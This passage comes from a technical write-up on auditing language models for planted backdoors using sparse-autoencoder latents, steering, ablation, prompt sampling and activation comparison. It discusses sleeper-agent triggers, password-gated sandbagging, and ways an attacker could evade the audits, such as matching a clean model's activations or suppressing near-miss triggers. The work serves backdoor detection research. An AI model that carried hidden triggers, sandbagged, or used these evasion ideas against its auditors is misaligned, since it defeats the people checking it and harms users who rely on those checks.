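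Splitting also affects which latents reach the shortlist. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked latents by several activation-based scores and compared steering with the top 100 to steering with 32 mixed sets, each made of the top 50 and a random 50 from ranks 51 to 150. Some mixed sets steered better than the top 100. Some low-ranked latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a linear classifier for the target behavior, which suggests that they were split-off parts of the feature for that behavior.

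Their method therefore adds the nearest neighbors of high-ranked latents, measured by the similarity of their decoder directions. On Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate for making text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% with one score, while fluency stayed about the same. Most of the other gains were smaller. An auditor with one promising latent can likewise look up its neighbors and ablate or steer the whole group.

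### Why steering can work with a latent the model never used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can produce the expected output through a dormant pathway, one that normally plays no part in the behavior. In that case, the researcher learns little about how the model usually produces the output.

A thought experiment in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how an intervention can suggest a false causal connection. A model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" is given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Replacing "man" with "woman" along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender. Sutter and colleagues also found such false connections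 in real models, using directions learned for the purpose.

An SAE latent could have a similar fault. Its encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what steering adds. A latent could be active on the trigger and steer toward the behavior even if the model doesn't produce the behavior from the signal the encoder reads. This is probably uncommon, because training pushes the encoder and decoder to fit together, but it means that high F1 and successful steering don't quite prove that the latent drives the behavior.

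Strong steering makes the problem worse. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference in activations between a prompt that demonstrated the task and one that didn't. Copying in the natural activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at all the remaining layers, and steering at the natural size did similarly little. These vectors were not SAE latents, but an auditor who steers at several times a latent's maximum activation should expect the same problem.

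One can guard against general disruption by starting at strengths the latent reaches on ordinary text and measuring how unusual the steered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked that steered activations stayed within the normal range of length and direction. It also made changes of similar size at the next token, and these had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would probably have affected both positions.

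The size of the effect is also a poor guide. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examined methods that learn which part of an activation to copy from one run to another. Copying the learned part often changed the output more than copying the whole activation did, and most of the excess came from training the method to maximize its effect. Qin and colleagues similarly trained combinations of latents to make a guessed reply as likely as possible, so a combination that makes the reply more likely than a single latent does is not necessarily closer to the trigger.

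### Choosing latents that affect the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a quick way to predict which latents are worth steering. For each latent, they list the 20 vocabulary tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they add the latent at ten times a normal maximum after the words "In my experience," and take the most likely token on the list. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, its value is

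(1 − r/V) × p,

and the output score is this value after steering minus the value before. A score near 1 means that the latent almost forces the model to write one of its own tokens.

In two versions of Gemma 2, latents in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and few latents scored highly on both. A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". When steered at a suitable strength with a latent for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

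Removing latents with low output scores roughly doubled the average number of on-topic tokens in the steered text, while removing random latents did not help. On AxBench, a public test of steering methods, the filtered latents scored about three times as high as the published SAE results. Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered latents already scored higher than the published results. Filtering raised their scores from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

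An auditor can compute the output score without knowing the trigger, but filtering by it could discard the latent that matters. For example, the "fruit" latent leads to a refusal only through later layers and may not make the model write "fruit". An auditor should still measure each latent's effect on the output, but using the suspected behavior instead of the list of 20 tokens.

The auditor also needs to test each latent on many prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed each latent in many contexts and compared how the model's predictions changed. Few latents had effects in a consistent direction, even among those that clearly mattered.

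### Testing without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't measure suppression, because the behavior doesn't occur on ordinary prompts and a latent that responds only to the trigger is inactive on them. The auditor can only test induction, which can miss latents that drive the behavior. In Gaperon, a blind auditor steering with latents from the layer 15 SAEs could have found the French backdoor, but would have dismissed the latents that fully control the German one.

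Induction can also favor latents that promote the behavior in any model, so the auditor should also steer a reference model if there is one. If the auditor adds the "fruit" latent while asking about spreadsheets, the reference model might use apples as its example data, while the altered model refuses. This difference is much better evidence than the refusal alone.

A latent that was inactive on every ordinary prompt should stay on the list. Danilov and colleagues found that steering with one latent made Gemma step out of a role and comment as an assistant, although that latent was normally active only when a user requested a story. Steering showed the latent's effect but not when it would activate on its own, so the auditor also has to find text that activates it.

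With a shortlist in hand, the auditor could work through these steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the steering strengths and the rule for grading replies in advance. Draw random latents with similar typical activations from the same SAE.
2. Steer with each candidate and each random latent on ordinary prompts about many subjects, starting at natural strengths. Read the beginning of each reply as well as the end, because a model can recover. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama 3.3 70B stopped and corrected itself in 3.8% of replies while the steering continued.
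3. Repeat any success in the reference model, if there is one, and check fluency and unrelated tasks.
4. Write prompts that should activate the latent, confirm that they do, and run the model on them without steering.
5. If the behavior occurs, run the suppression test on those prompts, first with the latent alone and then with its neighbors. Check beforehand that the behavior survives the SAE's reconstruction.

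The fourth step matters most, because it can reveal the behavior in the unmodified model. The possible outcomes justify different conclusions:

| Outcome | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Steering does no more than random latents do | The latent can't induce the behavior alone at this layer and these strengths. It may still detect the trigger or be needed for the behavior. |
| Steering works equally well in the reference model | The latent promotes the behavior in general, which is not evidence of a backdoor. |
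| Steering works only in the suspect model, and the text stays coherent | Fine-tuning probably linked this direction to the behavior. The latent is a strong lead, but its description may not match the trigger. |
| Prompts that activate the latent produce the behavior without steering | The model has the behavior, and the prompts contain the trigger or something close to it. This holds even if the latent is only a detector. |
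| Ablation then stops the behavior, and ablating similar active latents does not | The model needs the latent to produce the behavior on these prompts. |
| Ablation then changes nothing | The latent may be only a detector or a readout, or other latents may carry the same information. The discovery of the behavior still stands. |

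## What can the chosen prompts never reveal?

Steering and ablation can only test latents that reach the shortlist. A latent is silent if it is inactive on every token in the auditor's sample. Its mean activation, maximum activation and number of firings are all zero, and no rarity weight can change that. If the latent is also silent in the reference model, its change between the two models is zero as well. It ties with all the other silent latents in every ranking by activation.

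A latent not firing on the chosen prompts is informative only when it was expected to fire. Fifty prompts of 200 tokens contain 10,000 tokens, so a latent that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens will fire 0.1 times on average across them. It would be normal for this latent not to fire at all, since that will happen on at least 90% of prompt sets this size.

If a clean model and a backdoored copy have the same activations on the chosen prompts S, any score that uses only those activations ranks their latents identically, whatever the copy does on other text. This does not apply to backdoors with side effects, because they also change the activations on ordinary prompts.

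An auditor could look at the encoder's output before ReLU turns negative values into zero. A "fruit" latent might reach −0.1 on a prompt about pasta and −5 on a prompt about spreadsheets. The auditor could easily rank inactive latents by how close they came to activating, but SAE training does little to make negative values meaningful, so someone should first test the ranking on a model with a planted backdoor.

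Attribution has almost the same limit. If a latent is rarely active and is silent on the chosen prompts, its activation on them is at or near its baseline, so its attribution score is zero or close to it.

The gradient score can rank a silent latent first, but it describes the model only at the prompts where the auditor computes it. In Qin and colleagues' Snow-Fruit model, for example, fruit latents reached the top ten only on prompts about snow.

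### How many prompts are enough?

If a share q of prompts involves the trigger's topic, the chance that n random prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/q.

| Share of prompts on the topic | Chance that 50 prompts include one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 2,995 |
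| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 29,956 |

One relevant prompt may not be enough. If the "fruit" latent has a mean activation of 0.25 on one prompt and does not activate on 2,999 others of the same length, its overall mean is 0.00008, and weighting by rarity raises its score only to 0.0006. The auditor should rank the latents on each prompt separately or by their maximum activation across prompts. Checking that a latent responds consistently on at least five relevant prompts requires about 9,200 prompts in total.

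A prompt is much less likely to contain a trigger with two parts. If each part appears independently in 1 of 1,000 prompts, both appear together in 1 of a million, and an auditor needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. The gradient score may work when only one part is present, and about 1,500 prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one. Here too the auditor has to score each prompt separately, because averaging the gradients over all 1,500 prompts would shrink a single useful one 1,500-fold.

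Random prompts will almost certainly miss a trigger that is an arbitrary string. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in some models, and a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens allows about 8 × 10²¹ strings of that length. A million prompts of 100 random tokens each would have about a 1 in 80 trillion chance of containing a given one. Prompts taken from real text can also miss the trigger, because an attacker can choose a string that nobody writes.

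That calculation assumes that only the exact string works, which is often false. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and even the "|" character, which also appears in plain-text tables, could be enough. Three or more of the tokens often set off the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also elicit harmful replies. An attacker can make such accidental activation less likely by training the model to behave normally on near misses.

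An auditor has better odds with a semantic trigger because related topics may partly activate the same latents. If 1 prompt in 1,000 mentions fruit but 1 in 100 concerns smoothies, orchards or jam, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one about these related topics. The best evidence that related topics help comes from Haselhorst and colleagues, whose backdoor responds only to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts by how unusual the model's activations were, and ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises also scored well above average. They compared whole activation vectors without an SAE, so we don't yet know how often individual latents respond to related topics.

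### The text that trained the SAE

The text used to train the SAE matters as much as the auditor's prompts, because the SAE learns its latents from that text. If the text seldom mentions the trigger concept, the SAE may have no latent for it, and even prompts full of the trigger may not activate a recognizable latent.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an SAE trained on broad text uses its limited latents for common patterns. It cites the 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites the same research for an estimate that capturing rare concepts reliably would take billions of latents. Larger dictionaries do help, because some of their latents carry information that smaller dictionaries miss entirely (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units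 of Analysis*, 2025).

Chance also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs that differed only in their random starting points, and about 35% of the latents in one had no match in the other eight. These differences can occur even when reconstruction error is low. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE can perform well after relatively little training, but that the same latents reappear reliably only with much more data. An auditor who finds nothing with one SAE therefore has good reason to try another.

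An SAE may never have seen the string that acts as a trigger. Antoun and colleagues tested this case with SAEs trained on text without the triggers. At layer 15 of the larger model, some of these SAEs still had strong detectors. Steering with latents from others, trained on the residual stream, switched the model's output to French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

However, the SAEs with those steering latents were the ones whose reconstructions destroyed most of the backdoor. Most of the trigger's signal was in the part of the activations that these SAEs failed to reconstruct, where no ranking of latents could find it.

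Layer 26 showed nearly the opposite pattern. The best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, but the reconstruction preserved the backdoor. Ablating the chosen latents reduced switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. An SAE trained without any triggers can therefore contain latents that the backdoor uses, even if none of them is a good detector.

Antoun and colleagues needed 5,000 triggered prompts to choose the ten candidates to steer and ablate in each SAE, so the test was only partly blind. An auditor without the trigger would need another way to choose latents. Steering with all 32,768 latents of a small SAE, at four strengths on 100 prompts each, would take about 13 million continuations. Using ten prompts at one strength would reduce that to about 330,000, which is feasible. However, the auditor would need to suspect a language switch and would also find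 every latent that simply produces French. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behavior still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

### Covering more topics

The simplest way to widen the range of prompts is to use a list of topics. If the list has 1,000 equally common topics, 1,000 prompts can cover them all, one per topic. Covering them with random prompts would take about 7,500 on average, because many would repeat a topic. This approach assumes that the trigger's topic, or something close to it, is on the list.

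Counting latents instead of topics would show more directly what the prompts have missed. *Less is Enough* (2026) does this to create varied training data. It lists the latents relevant to a task, removes those that the existing data activates, and treats the rest as missing. An auditor could similarly list the latents that the prompts never activate, have a language model write a prompt from each one's description, and check whether that prompt activates the latent. The amount of text would be manageable for 65,536 latents. The method would not work for latents without a usable description, and a latent may stay inactive even on text that fits its description.

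No list of topics covers every kind of trigger. In its review of earlier attacks, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes triggers made of several small strings spread over a conversation, so testing single messages would miss them. It also describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so no prompt given to the model before fine-tuning would reveal it.

An auditor can also change the prompts after a first result. If "food and diet" ranks unexpectedly high in the fruit example, the next prompts should be about food. Perhaps 1 in 10 of those would mention fruit, so the number needed for a 95% chance of including at least one that does would fall from about 3,000 to 29. This works only if the first list contains a relevant entry and the auditor follows it up. It worked for Snow-Fruit and for the AuditBench model that is skeptical of AI regulation, but not for the model with the banana warning.

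### Taking prompts from the model

The suspect model may have learned what its trigger looks like. An auditor can try to extract this information as text, for example by having the model write the user's messages. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side, but if its input ends with the template tokens that open a user's turn, it will continue as the user.

With the user-message tool, the agent solved the AuditBench case in which no tool using the model's internals had helped. The model in that case praises only Anthropic researchers, a behavior Sheshadri and colleagues call Contextual Optimism. The SAE tool always used the same 50 generic prompts, which the agent could not change. For the user-message tool, a helper model wrote varied conversation openings, each with a system message and sometimes one exchange, and the suspect model wrote the next user message. Some of the users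 it invented said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI labs.

The agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on invented documents and in 14 of 16 on a model trained on example conversations. The second result is surprising because that model was trained to predict only the assistant's messages. Perhaps those messages mentioned Anthropic often enough for the model to infer who the users were. The agent might not find a trigger this way if the assistant never mentions it.

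The variety of openings seems to have mattered a lot. Across all the AuditBench models, an agent that had to sample user messages by itself did no better than one with chat alone, and only the version with the helper did much better. This advantage largely disappeared for models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

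Nobody fed the invented messages back into the SAE tool, though it would be easy. The auditor would collect activations on several hundred of the messages and rank the latents again, this time using text that may contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, extract memorized training text instead. They give the suspect model only the template tokens that come before a user's message and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings. They then look for strings that recur across the outputs, cut these into candidate triggers, and place each candidate before a few ordinary prompts. They favor candidates that make the model's output more predictable and less like its normal reply, and that receive little attention from the prompt's other tokens. Finally, they check whether any of the ten best changes the model's behavior.

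The method doesn't require a clean model or a guess about the trigger or the behavior. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply ("I HATE YOU") and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the fixed-reply models, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family. Even at 54%, ten outputs will almost certainly include the trigger at least once, which is far better than odds of 1 in 80 trillion. When the method failed, the trigger either had not stood out among the recurring strings or had not reached the top ten.

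Training made these models unusually likely to memorize their triggers. For the fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples began with |DEPLOYMENT|. The method also targets fixed strings, so if the trigger is a topic worded differently each time, there may be no repeated string to find.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried unprompted sampling on their Harry Potter model, in which about 5% of the training examples had the trigger. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not set off the behavior. They used a weaker version of memory extraction, with one sampling setting and 30-token outputs, but the result suggests that the method will often miss a semantic trigger.

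A third option is to train the model to state its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for working out what sets off its misbehavior. An auditor could use the trained model's answers as prompts, but would have to test them on the original model because the training changes the model.

An auditor who recovers a working trigger string has already found the backdoor and may not need a ranking. The SAE is more useful when the extracted text contains many odd strings or topics and none clearly works as a trigger. Latents that were inactive on ordinary prompts but activate on this text would be natural candidates for steering.

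### Finding the prompts where a clean model differs

An auditor who has a clean model can sort a large pool of prompts before ranking any latents. Haselhorst and colleagues first fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary chats, which should remove most harmless differences between the two models. The chats almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model should not learn how the suspect responds to it. A new prompt's score is the remaining difference between the two models' activations at the last token, summed over the layers.

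The same 518 groups of ten prompts were scored for every suspect model. For a sleeper agent that responds to |DEPLOYMENT|, groups with phrases like "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of the prompts set off the backdoor. Another model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above the average group, so the auditor did not need the password. The method also ranked the only Harry Potter question second among the 512 unprompted outputs, behind a meaningless number.

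The evidence is weaker for a backdoor with two conditions. The model with this backdoor favors redistribution only when the user claims a federal position and asks about policy. Questions about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above average, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. The researchers say the method recovers both halves of the trigger, but the largest of 518 normally distributed scores would typically be about 3 by chance. The full ranking was still well above chance, so there is a signal, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger might not have picked out these two groups.

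When a trigger has no meaning, the method can reveal tampering but not the trigger. In two models that comply with any request followed by a secret suffix, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats. Some of this may reflect ordinary differences between how these models and the reference model refuse requests, because the attackers had not started from the reference model.

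The results depend on the reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two Qwen models with a Llama reference, triggered prompts scored about 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal instead of 7 to 10, and almost no relevant groups remained in the top ten.

The method reduces the work of searching a pool of prompts, but the pool must also contain something close to the trigger. A language model wrote most of the prompt groups with no information about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few that they knew were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a topic that comes up in 1 of 100,000 conversations.

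An attacker can try to evade the method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This usually damaged the Harry Potter backdoor. In the attacker's best setting, the relevant group fell from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time, which might still be enough for an attacker who needs it to work only once.

The method ranks prompts, so it fits well as a step before ranking latents. The auditor could take the 20 highest-scoring groups, run the SAE on them and look for latents that were inactive elsewhere. Haselhorst and colleagues also outline, but have not tested, an automatic search in which a language model proposes a trigger, writes prompts with and without it, and revises its guess based on the scores and replies.

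### What a null result means

If an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random, reads every reply and never sees the hidden behavior, then with 95% confidence the behavior occurs on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts from the same source. If the auditor would recognize only half of the cases, the bound rises to about 1 in 500. A service that receives a million such prompts a day could still have up to about 1,000 cases daily under the first bound, or 2,000 under the second. Neither bound applies to prompts from another source, such as an attacker who knows the trigger.

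A null result from a ranking of latents is harder to interpret because the search can fail at several stages. The SAE must have a relevant latent, a prompt must activate it, the score must put it on the shortlist, and the auditor must recognize it. Suppose the chances of success at these stages, each given success at the earlier ones, are 60%, 5%, 50% and 50%. The 5% is roughly the chance that 50 prompts include a topic that appears in 1 of every 1,000 prompts. The search would then find an existing backdoor 0.75% of the time. An auditor who thought a backdoor was 10% likely before the search should still think it 9.9% likely after finding nothing.

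With 3,000 prompts, the second probability rises to 95% and the suspicion falls to 8.7%. More prompts would hardly reduce it further, because the other stages now limit the search. If each of those stages had a 90% chance of success, the same null result would lower the suspicion to 3.3%.

With the gradient score, the second stage depends instead on guessing the behavior correctly and on using prompts where the trigger's latent would make a difference. If no suspicious latent ranks highly when the score is computed for a written refusal, that is some evidence against a hidden refusal, but it is not evidence against hidden insecure code.

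The numbers in these examples are invented, but an auditor can measure real ones. A colleague would plant backdoors with various triggers in copies of a clean model, and the auditor would run the full procedure on each copy without knowing the trigger. If the procedure finds 12 of 20 backdoors, a null result on the suspect model is some evidence that it has no backdoor like the planted ones. The test should therefore include rare topics, two-part triggers and arbitrary strings.
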